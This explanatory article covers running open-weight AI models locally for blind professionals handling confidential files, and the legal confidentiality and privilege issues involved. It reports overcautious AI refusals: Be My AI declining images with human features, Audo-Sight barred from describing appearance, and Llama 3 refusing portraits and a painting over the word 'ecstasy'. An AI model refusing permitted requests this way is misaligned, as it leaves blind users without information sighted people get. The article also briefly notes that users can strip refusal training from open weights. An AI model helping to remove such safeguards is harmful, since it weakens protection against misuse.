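# Running open-weight AI locally for accessibility and confidentiality, and what it costs in safety

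## What does it mean to run an AI model locally?

An AI model runs locally when the computer running it belongs to the user or their organisation and sends nothing to an outside service. Most people instead use AI through an app, with the computing done in a company's data centre. Running models locally has become practical because many developers now publish their models' weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. Some people run one to save money or to work offline. Lawyers and clinicians have another reason, because they handle other people's confidential information, and those who are blind may also need a machine's help to read it.

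### One page, two routes

A blind lawyer might receive a scanned contract from a client. Her screen reader, software that speaks a computer's contents or shows them in braille, needs text, but a scan is an image, so the software can't read the contract to her. Ordinary character-recognition software can often convert a clean printed page to text, but it is less reliable with handwritten amendments and can't determine whether both parties signed. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can attempt all of this. She can use one through a cloud service or run one on her laptop.

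Suppose she picks the cloud. The app encrypts the page before sending it, so her internet provider can see which service she is contacting but not what the page says. If the app's maker rents its model from another company, the page may pass through the app maker's servers in readable form before it reaches the company that hosts the model. An ordinary server has to decrypt the page before a model can work on it, and the host's systems and any employee with enough access can then read it. The host may also run automated misuse checks on the page and the answer before sending the answer back by the same route.

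The contract determines what happens to the copy left behind. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes three kinds of service. Some charge less in return for the right to train on whatever customers send. Others promise not to train on it but may keep it for some days.还 others promise zero data retention, meaning that they do not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, though such promises usually carry exceptions. Morgan runs Ollama, a company that gains when firms switch to open-weight models, but a customer can check this part of his account against any provider's terms. While a copy exists, a hacker might steal it or a court might order the host to hand it over. For a lawyer, that raises the question of privilege, the rule that bars the use of certain communications, such as those between lawyer and client, as evidence.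 Some hosts now offer confidential computing, in which the page stays inside protected hardware that the host cannot read and that gives cryptographic evidence of which software is running.

On the laptop, a program such as Ollama or LM Studio loads the model's weights from disk into memory. The lawyer opens the scan, the model turns it into text and the screen reader speaks the text. Nobody at the company that made the model learns that the contract exists, but other people might. The program may save a history of her questions, a backup service may copy that history to the cloud, and her firm's IT staff can probably open both. Malware on the laptop could read everything. Some programs list hosted models in the same menu as local ones, so she has to check which she has picked (turning off the Wi-Fi is a rough but decent test). Running the model locally also doesn't affect copies that already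 exist, so if the contract came by email, the email provider still has one.

### Local, open and unmonitored

"Local", "open" and "private" describe different things: where a model runs, whether its weights are public, and whether anyone monitors its use. Most combinations of the three exist, but people often use the words interchangeably.

The lawyer's laptop might run Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight vision-language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. This setup is local, open and unmonitored. If her firm runs the same model on a server in its own office and logs every prompt, the setup is still local and open, but her employer monitors its use. The firm could also add a guard model, a separate and usually small model that checks requests or answers against a policy.

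A closed model can also run locally. Google builds Gemini Nano into its Pixel phones, where it works without a connection, but doesn't publish the weights for others to run and alter. Any model that runs on a personal phone, laptop or pair of glasses is called an on-device model, whether its weights are open or closed. Processing data on the phone gives its owner privacy, while Google still controls what goes into the model.

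Open-weight models often run on remote servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has public weights, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Hardly anyone owns a machine that can hold it, so people rent it from a host. This is now a common way to use AI. According to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, open-weight models' share of the traffic through Vercel's gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. A contract sent to a rented open-weight model is as exposed as one sent to a closed model on the same terms.

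Claude and ChatGPT, when used through a browser, are remote and closed, and the company hosting the model monitors what users ask and receive. It can block a request, ban an account or report a user. Zero data retention does not by itself stop this monitoring, because a host can check a request while processing it and keep nothing afterwards.

"Open" also means less than it seems to. Gillin notes that developers of open-weight models do not necessarily release the training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the standard definition of open source AI and found that none provided the information about training data that the definition requires. The lawyer can run and alter such a model, but she cannot find out what data it was trained on.

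### Which models fit on which machines

Memory usually decides what a machine can run. A parameter is a single number, the computer stores it in some number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory for the weights (gigabytes) ≈ parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them at home commonly compress them to about 4.

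| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | Almost any phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A high-end phone or an ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 24 GB of memory or more |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre processors |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A very large server, or several |

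The formula gives a minimum. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, lists 16 to 19 gigabytes for the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, while the formula gives 13.5. Part of the difference is that a "4-bit" file usually averages more than 4 bits per parameter, because the software keeps the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The model also needs working memory for the document it is reading, and longer documents need more. The lawyer's screen reader and everything else running on her laptop need memory too. Phones have even less room. For *Consumer Inference Systems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis uses two phones with 12 gigabytes of memory, the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, and includes only models that fit within 8 gigabytes, including working memory.

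Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, or word fragment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. This makes the model faster, but the machine still has to keep all the parameters available because the model may use different ones for the next token.

Compression, which engineers call quantisation, works by rounding. A 16-bit parameter can take any of 65,536 values, and a 4-bit parameter only 16. The software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 available values. Done carefully, this loses little quality. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3.8 27B at 3.84 bits per parameter kept 99.63% of the original's quality. ByteShape makes the compressed version, so this is a vendor's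 figure. It is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the lost quality affects, say, the digits in a payment schedule. Compression can also go too far. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a personal blog's account of running the model on a desktop Mac, uses the heading "brain damage, measured" for its 1-bit test.

A model that fits may still be slow. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running a 17-gigabyte version of the same model on his own machines. He waited 21 minutes for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle because, at its default setting, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of answer, at about 20 tokens a second. A 500-word page of contract is perhaps 700 tokens, so with the reasoning turned off the lawyer would have her text in a little over half a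 minute, plus the time the model needs to process the image.

### How far behind the best models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each leading open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

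The gap looks wider when measured in points on harder tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main measure, the Intelligence Index, so that 60% of it comes from private test sets or held-out answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 behind on the new one. Closed models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 in November, second to Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 or 47, at least 15 points behind the leader.

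The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the public questions may leak into the training data. Either way, the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will handle an unpublished contract. The lag also varies by task. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, but its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly.

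None of these leading models fits on a laptop. For models that do, Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on MiniCPM5 reports scores on the new index of 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, 11 for the 15-billion-parameter MiniCPM5 and 14 for the 36-billion-parameter K2 Horizon MoVA. These are far below Kimi's 46 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 62.

Qwen3.8 27B may well do better than these three. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives it 52 on the version of the index in use in August, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, 66 in early September. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, so the 52 does not place Qwen above Kimi. Mozilla estimated in September that the best model for a single graphics card was 23 points behind the leader. That is hard to reconcile with the 14-point gap between Qwen and Claude, unless Mozilla left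 Qwen out.

How much this matters to the lawyer depends on what she asks. A model needs little stored knowledge to read a printed clause aloud, but it needs a great deal to answer whether the clause is enforceable, and small models do badly at such questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones, a score below zero means that wrong answers outnumber right ones. MiniCPM5 scored −2, Qwen3.8 27B −6 and K2 Horizon MoVA −11, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.

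Laptop models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that pace holds, the lawyer and everyone else will soon be able to run something close to today's cloud models on their own machines. Open-weight models can already do some dangerous things. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, one of the larger open-weight models, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

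The lawyer's laptop keeps her client's contract private because nobody else sees what she asks. It would give the same privacy to someone asking an open-weight model to help with an attack. A cloud host could notice and close that person's account, but a model on a private machine has no host. The user can also train away the model's habit of refusing, and the developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. Local use of open weights therefore gives up several misuse safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping someone do serious harm. The size of that loss depends on the marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The benefit is that the lawyer does not have to send her client's contract to a company or find a colleague to read it to her.

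## Why do blind professionals need private AI assistance?

A sighted lawyer can read a scanned contract privately, but a blind lawyer has to share it to find out what it says if character-recognition software can't handle the scan. Before AI could describe images, that meant showing it to a relative, a workmate, a volunteer on the video-call app Be My Eyes, or an agent at Aira, a paid service whose staff work under confidentiality agreements.

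practicePRO (2014), a risk-management programme for Ontario lawyers, profiled Ernst Ashurov, a Toronto litigator who by 2006 could no longer read print. He ran a criminal and general practice using two main programs, one of them the screen reader JAWS. Because the software had limits, he developed his own strategies for court appearances and for images and video.

Human help reduces privacy even when the helper is discreet, because the helper learns what is on the page. A blind lawyer can decide to trust her brother with her own bank statement, but she can't make that decision for a client whose contract she needs to read, and her professional duties may forbid sharing it.

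The core of the argument from equal access is that many jobs involve reading confidential material, which sighted people do alone, so a blind person in the same job needs a way to do it alone too. Law firms and hospitals already employ assistants who see confidential papers, and an employer could pay one of them to read aloud, which would keep the papers inside the organization. But a blind lawyer would then have to work around the assistant's hours, a sole practitioner may have no assistant, and asking for help can reveal her blindness to people who didn't know.

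Blind professionals can lose work by disclosing their blindness. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant had not told some clients about being blind and preferred it that way. Another had lost projects by mentioning his blindness, and one client ended his contract within days. Both liked that AI could handle visual tasks before their blindness came up. The second also used AI to reformat his code the way a sighted developer would.

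Using an AI screen reader can also create records that reading by eye does not. According to *M365 accessibility considerations and risks associated with vision related tools* (2022), a legal commentary on Microsoft's office software, organisations may have to preserve the text that an AI screen reader generates from images, in case of litigation. Running the model on a lawyer's own laptop wouldn't remove that duty.

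### How 21 people handle private papers

Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision adults in the United States for an hour each between November 2024 and January 2025. Fourteen were totally blind and seven had some light perception. The researchers recruited them through organisations that serve blind people and accepted only those who already used generative AI. After asking about everyday use, they asked each person about six situations: checking one's appearance before meeting someone, tidying the house for guests, vetting a photo for social media, sharing a document with an employer or someone else, reading other people's private documents at work, and navigating an airport.

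Participants disagreed about whether to use AI to read their medical records. One woman used ChatGPT and Be My AI, the image describer from Be My Eyes, to understand her mammogram and MRI reports. Previously she would have asked her sister to ask her brother-in-law, or booked another appointment. AI gave her privacy from her relatives, and she "liked the idea of being private". Another woman wanted to keep her records private from technology companies, so she took them to her family or to Aira agents instead.

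People made similar compromises with financial documents. A woman who needed to read a tax document at night would use Be My AI or Microsoft's Seeing AI, because she wouldn't show it to a volunteer and didn't want to wake her family. She trusted AI more than volunteers, but not more than her family. A man preferred a bonded volunteer for his credit card, but had used Be My Eyes' AI to read a handwritten cheque, knowing that this might expose his bank details.

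Another man used Seeing AI to sort his post. He pointed out that a letter might contain something very private, and that he wouldn't know this when he opened it with AI. A blind reader may discover that a page is sensitive only by sending it to a cloud service, and so may be unable to follow the common advice to keep sensitive pages away from such services.

Some participants took their own precautions. One captured documents in several rounds so that a leak would be less likely to expose everything, and another deleted material as soon as a task was done. A third wouldn't give AI a photo of a birthday dinner at an expensive restaurant, because he thought he was under surveillance and could lose his disability benefits.

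Sharma and colleagues found that participants wanted on-device processing in all six situations, which covered faces, homes, location, and medical and financial papers. Participants also wanted guarantees of zero retention. Some would have settled for less. One man asked to keep his document out of the cloud, or at least to see a message that "your file is processed with industry-standard encryption". That message would give him very little assurance, since an ordinary host could still read the file. His answer shows demand for confidentiality more clearly than demand for local deployment.

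A sample of 21 people who already use AI can show a range of habits, but not how common each habit is. Few of them could afford newer devices such as smart glasses. The paper discloses that one of its eight authors also works for Apple, which has a commercial interest in on-device processing.

### A larger survey

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,735 US adults, 1,070 with disabilities, and asked those who used AI image description how they would rather have sensitive information read. Among blind and low-vision users, 60% preferred an AI tool to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. The corresponding figures for sighted users were 55% and 21%.

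A 44-point drop is hard to dismiss, even though the question was about hypothetical tools. It also goes against the assumption that disabled people will give up privacy to gain access, which *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) describes as common. In that paper's analysis of the same survey, only 17% of disabled users preferred the tool that shared images, compared with 28% of non-disabled users.

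Still, the question grouped on-device models with cloud services that delete everything immediately, so the survey can't show how many people would choose an on-device model over such a service. Across the whole sample, 55% of respondents thought AI was less private than working with humans, and 16% thought it was more private.

### When the file belongs to someone else

Several participants in Sharma and colleagues' study handled other people's information at work, in finance, education and social services. None is identified as a lawyer or clinician. One man had used generative AI in jobs that included reviewing documents to decide who qualified for benefits. Another participant kept student records and grades out of Google's Gemini but used language models to write training material. A man in finance said he would ask his boss before using AI on confidential papers. A former accessibility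 tester had the arrangement closest to local deployment, reviewing clients' proprietary documents on a closed system and avoiding bringing in third parties.

Sharma and colleagues describe professionals, most of them without formal guidance or vetted tools, deciding for themselves how to use AI on disability paperwork, identity documents and student files. They can use a cloud service and risk exposing a client's information, or avoid it and go back to asking a colleague. Distrust alone may not stop people from using AI. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 people with various disabilities, many of whom kept using generative AI out of necessity despite their scepticism.

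Some respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey said that their workplaces disallowed AI tools because of privacy concerns, and that the tools would meaningfully improve their work. The Foundation doesn't say how many. These workers might only be able to use a tool that kept documents on the employer's own machines, and only if the employer made an exception for it.

None of these studies followed blind lawyers or clinicians using offline models. Extending the findings from benefits assessors to lawyers seems reasonable, because both read other people's files. It is less certain that people who ask for on-device processing would keep using it if it were slow or inaccurate. Mistakes can also undo the privacy gain. Two of Sharma's participants went back to asking their daughters for help after an app misread money or a bill.

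Deaf professionals and those who dictate because they can't use a keyboard have a related problem. A deaf doctor who uses a cloud service to caption a consultation sends the patient's words to that service, and a lawyer who dictates a letter through one sends it the whole letter. Hanuschock and Silverman report that just over half of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users in the survey used AI captions every day. But the researchers asked only users of image description about sensitive material, so caption users' preferences on this are unknown.

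### Hiding what the photographer can't see

Another approach is to remove the private details and send the rest to the cloud. A sighted person can do this by cropping a photograph or putting a thumb over an account number, but a blind person may not know that the number is in the picture or that a roommate's prescription is lying next to the page.

Asking a cloud service to check doesn't solve this. One of Sharma's participants asked an app whether a child appeared in a photo before she shared it, and another used Be My AI to make sure his apartment number wasn't visible. Those checks protected them from their social media followers, but if the image went to a server, the service had already received whatever they were trying to hide. To keep the details from the service as well, the software has to find and cover them before the image leaves the device.

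In *Beyond Blanket Masking*, Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a system that covers only the riskiest details in a photo. They tested it on 1,028 photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of stand-ins for 16 categories of private objects, such as fake credit cards. One model finds the object and separates it from the background. Others turn it upright, read its text and sort the text by type. The system then blacks out the high-risk text.

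To decide which personal information counts as high-risk, the researchers used 5,906 news stories about identity theft. They ranked each type by the financial losses linked to it and by how often its exposure led to the exposure of other information. Names, addresses and Social Security numbers scored particularly high.

The researchers compared this method with blacking out the whole object and with blacking out all the text on it. Two people rated each masked version of 168 photographs from 1 (complete exposure) to 5 (perfect masking). The researchers also asked three vision-language models whether the private object was in the picture. The recognition figures below are averages across the three models.

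| What the software covers | Masking quality, out of 5 | Object recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not rated | 76.4% |
| The whole object | 4.2 | 20.5% |
| All text on the object | 4.0 | 54.6% |
| High-risk text only | 3.9 | 65.2% |

Covering only the high-risk text improved recognition by about 45 percentage points over covering the whole object, but slightly reduced masking quality. It also left 26% more of the image visible, and the share of realistic questions that the models judged answerable rose by 11%. The researchers relied on the models' judgements because they had no correct answers to compare them with. Even with only the high-risk text covered, the models judged fewer than 40% of the questions answerable for every type of object, and fewer than 5% for empty pill bottles.

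For a confidential file, the software's individual failures matter more than its average performance, because one missed name can be enough to identify a client. In some blurred photographs, the software missed details that a person could still make out. It left the name visible on a partly photographed credit card and overlooked another name in the body of a letter. It also struggled with signatures, barcodes and QR codes.

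The software also hides the wrong information for legal and medical work. A system designed around identity theft would cover the names of the parties to a contract, which the lawyer needs, and might leave the terms of a confidential settlement visible. Prescriptions did relatively badly in the test partly because the software covered diagnoses. Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues (2020) had already developed a broader taxonomy of private visual content from interviews with 18 blind people, and Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on financial loss leaves out embarrassment and distress.

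Masking works better for simpler questions. In an example from Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?*, a user wants to know what kind of form she is holding, and the model can still identify it as an annual performance report after the software has removed the names and figures. But someone who has to read the whole report needs those figures. And a laptop powerful enough to run several models to mask a page could probably run a model that reads the page.

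### When a filter withholds the picture

A private tool is still inadequate if it leaves out information its user needs. One woman in Sharma and colleagues' study complained that overly cautious descriptions reduced a photo of friends to "two people", without names, skin tone or gender. She understood the privacy concern, but a sighted person looking at the same photo would have had all of those details.

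Sometimes the filter has blocked the image entirely. The National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, recalled in its *2024 Resolutions* that a version of Be My AI wouldn't describe any image containing an identifiable characteristic of a human being, including pictures of the person holding the phone. It called the tool "useless until the problem was fixed".

Well-meaning developers can cause the same problem. *Audo-Sight* (2025), an assistant for blind users, screened its answers for insults and for brush-offs such as "never mind, it's a visual thing", and was also instructed not to describe colours or a person's appearance. A blind barrister choosing a tie for court would have good reason to ask about both.

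These filters protect people who appear in images, as the Federation's resolution also asks, because a tool that named every face would help a stalker identify a stranger. But naming a stranger is different from telling a user which of her friends is on the left. When a filter doesn't distinguish between these requests, much of the burden falls on people who can't look for themselves. Filters may also affect professional work. A criminal lawyer might need a description of an injury, and a doctor might need one of a patient's body, although nobody in these studies reported a refusal of that kind.

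Running a model locally doesn't necessarily remove its content filter. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) reports that Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, refused to describe photographic portraits. The model also refused to describe a painting called *Saint Francis in Ecstasy*, apparently because ecstasy is the name of a drug, and suggested using the Italian title instead. With open weights, a blind user can get around these refusals by switching to a less restrictive model or retraining this one, but doing so also removes a safeguard against misuse.

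### What disability advocates ask for

The American Foundation for the Blind has favoured on-device tools most explicitly. For *Empowering or Excluding* (2025), its researchers consulted 32 experts from industry, government, policy and academia, who agreed that on-device text recognition would be especially useful to blind and low-vision people. Hanuschock and Silverman's 2026 report goes further, recommending that developers let users switch easily between cloud and on-device processing or choose on-device processing permanently. It also recommends that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent.

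The National Federation of the Blind's 2024 resolution urges Congress and federal agencies to allow detailed descriptions "without undue restrictions" and to prevent the storage or misuse of images in ways that violate other people's rights. It doesn't mention on-device AI, and a cloud service with strict retention rules could meet both requests.

A closed model on a phone could satisfy the Foundation's request for on-device processing, so neither organisation's position depends on open weights. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a White House consultation, comes closer to asking for them. It supports open-source AI so that disabled people and accessibility specialists can help develop models and check that they meet accessibility needs. It also raises the privacy risks of the data that assistive tools collect. If a closed model on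 a phone won't describe a face, a blind user has to wait for the manufacturer to change it.

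## What do confidentiality rules require of lawyers and clinicians who use AI?

Most confidentiality rules let lawyers and clinicians use cloud AI if they choose the service carefully and have the right contract with its provider. The exceptions usually come from a judge or a client.

People often confuse the three kinds of rule that matter here. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality forbids her to reveal what she knows about a client, in or out of court. Privilege is narrower and limits only what can be used as evidence. Data-protection law, which includes health privacy law, controls how organisations handle information about identifiable people. Complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the others. Court orders can add further limits, so a blind lawyer could send a scanned document to a cloud host on terms that her state bar accepts and still break a judge's order about the documents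 in that case.

### What lawyers owe their clients

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Model Rule 1.6 covers all information relating to the representation of a client and requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure. Under the official commentary, lawyers should weigh the sensitivity of the information and the likelihood of a leak against the cost of further precautions and any harm they do to the lawyer's work for the client. The last factor helps a blind lawyer, because a precaution that prevents her from reading a contract also harms her client.

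The Association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Before entering a client's information into a tool, a lawyer must find out who else might gain access to it, by reading the terms of use and privacy policy or asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer first needs the client's informed consent. This requires explaining the particular risks and benefits, so a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion neither bans cloud AI nor recommends local models. It is advisory, since the states enforce their own rules, but the Texas ethics committee took a similar approach in Opinion 705 (February 2025). Older guidance on cloud storage is similar. Roth and Wexler note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that most state ethics opinions let lawyers use cloud services if they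 take reasonable steps to protect client information.

A model on the lawyer's own laptop avoids most of this inquiry because no outside company receives the file. Opinion 512 still warns about tools used only within one firm, since a system that learns from one client's files could reveal them to colleagues acting for another client. A downloaded model doesn't learn from ordinary use because its weights don't change. But the risk arises if the firm retrains the model on its files or connects it to a shared document store.

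Lawyers also have to check the model's output. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York court rule, in force since June 2026, that requires practitioners to certify that their filings contain no fabricated citations. Small models produce more made-up answers than the best cloud models do, so lawyers who use them for legal research will have more to check.

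### The Heppner case

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. On his own initiative, he used the consumer version of Claude to write reports about his possible defence, and entered some information his lawyers had given him. In November the FBI searched his home and seized documents and devices, including about 31 records of these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege over the records.

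In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave these reasons for refusing attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege doesn't cover a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim.
- Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected inputs and outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
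- Heppner didn't use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. His lawyers said that he meant to discuss the results with them, which Rakoff thought made this a closer question, but they hadn't told him to use it.

Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. He also relied on the work product doctrine, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers hadn't written or requested the documents, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them. In a footnote, Rakoff added that any privileged information Heppner had typed into Claude had lost its protection, just as if he had shared it with any other third party.

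Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says that some commentators overstated the ruling when they took it to mean that using AI always destroys privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?* (2026) points out that Rakoff didn't decide what would happen if a lawyer used the AI herself or asked her client to use it, or if the client used a secure enterprise service. He did suggest that a chatbot used on a lawyer's instructions might count as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant or other expert sometimes does.

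A local model would have helped Heppner only in part. He would have had a much better argument that his notes were confidential, because he wouldn't have shared them with Anthropic under its privacy policy. Rakoff distinguished the documents from notes a client makes for his lawyer because Heppner had first shared the contents with a third party. But a local model isn't a lawyer either, and his lawyers still wouldn't have asked for the reports. It also wouldn't have kept the documents from the FBI, since agents found them in his home rather than getting them from Anthropic.

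### Courts that protected AI chats

On the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a federal court in Michigan reached a very different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Rakoff's written opinion, issued a week later, doesn't mention *Warner*. Other courts have since followed *Warner*. All the rulings below date from 2026.

| Ruling | Who used the chatbot | What the court protected |
|---|---|---|
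| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, February | A criminal defendant with lawyers, acting alone | Nothing |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Her AI materials |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | His preparation for the case, but not the name of the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | A party with lawyers in a commercial dispute | ChatGPT conversations, except pages that weren't genuine work product |
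| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | His whole ChatGPT account, which the plaintiffs had demanded from OpenAI |

The disagreement is mostly about work product. Telling an outsider generally destroys attorney-client privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if sharing it gives it to an opponent or makes an opponent much more likely to get it. The Michigan judge held that using ChatGPT did neither. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) quotes his description of AI programs as "tools, not persons" and his warning that the opposite rule would remove protection from almost every modern way of drafting.

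In the Colorado case, *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) reasoned that email also passes through a company's servers, yet nobody thinks a Gmail user has given up all privacy. She distinguished Heppner because the civil rules protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, and because someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. The Texas judge went further and openly disagreed with Heppner, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, though he was applying a state rule with different wording.

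Roth and Wexler think Rakoff got the law wrong. Attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, such as interpreters or accountants, when those conversations are necessary for the lawyer's work, whether the lawyer or the client brought the helper in. They would apply the same test to chatbots. They also note that the federal criminal rules protect documents made by a defendant from discovery. Rakoff had said this rule didn't apply because the FBI obtained the papers with a search warrant. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

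The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's decision on privilege and treats the chatbot as something a person converses with. Roth and Wexler partly agree. They reject the idea that a chatbot is just a notepad, because people use it to acquire expertise as well as to organise their thoughts.

This distinction could help a blind lawyer. A model that reads a client's letter aloud does much the same job as an interpreter, and she has a stronger case for needing it than a sighted lawyer who wants a summary. Asking the same model whether a clause is enforceable is closer to consulting an expert. None of the five rulings involved a lawyer using AI to read, so this argument is untested.

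Even the generous rulings would give her only limited protection. Work product covers preparation for litigation, and a lawyer checking a routine sale contract usually isn't preparing for any. A client can't make the contract privileged by sending it to her. She needs to protect the client's request for advice and her own thinking. Roth and Wexler say that a lawyer who exposes those without permission generally doesn't destroy the privilege, because it belongs to the client. But according to Bloomberg Government's article, careless AI use could lead to a lost case and a malpractice suit. Other courts may also be stricter. Copeman, in *US courts find privilege applies to use of public AI tools*, considers Warner and Morgan more flexible about confidentiality than other recent US and UK cases.

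### Documents from the other side

In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents, often under a judge's protective order limiting what the recipient may do with them. These orders now contain some of the most specific rules on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) reports that judges have used these orders to control how litigants handle data without first settling the harder questions about privilege.

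In Morgan, the Colorado judge Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless a contract stops the provider from training on them or disclosing them to anyone who isn't essential to the service. The contract must also let the user delete the documents, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that this would exclude most, if not all, cheap and free AI tools, and that people without lawyers might be unable to get or afford an enterprise account. A blind sole practitioner could have the same difficulty.

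In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a case brought by residents near a chemical plant in Kansas City, the judge imposed a broader ban, barring both sides from putting any document received in the case into an "open" AI tool, whether or not it was confidential. According to Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026), the judge thought it practically impossible to retrieve a document once a public model had trained on it. Two defendants were also subject to European data-protection law. The parties may still use "closed" tools, but *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they must give written notice first.

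Smith, whose employer Everlaw sells software for reviewing legal documents, uses "open" for public services that train on whatever users upload, and "closed" for secure services whose contracts forbid this. This distinction is unrelated to open weights. By Smith's definition, ChatGPT's consumer version is open, and an open-weight model running on a laptop is much closer to closed. A lawyer who told a court that she was using "an open model" could easily give the wrong impression.

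The wording of these orders can also cause problems for lawyers who use local models. Read literally, the Colorado order permits AI only when a contract restricts the provider. A lawyer who downloads a model usually has no such contract, because the developer never receives the documents. She would meet the order's purpose but lack the required contract, so she should probably ask the judge to confirm that a local model is acceptable before using one.

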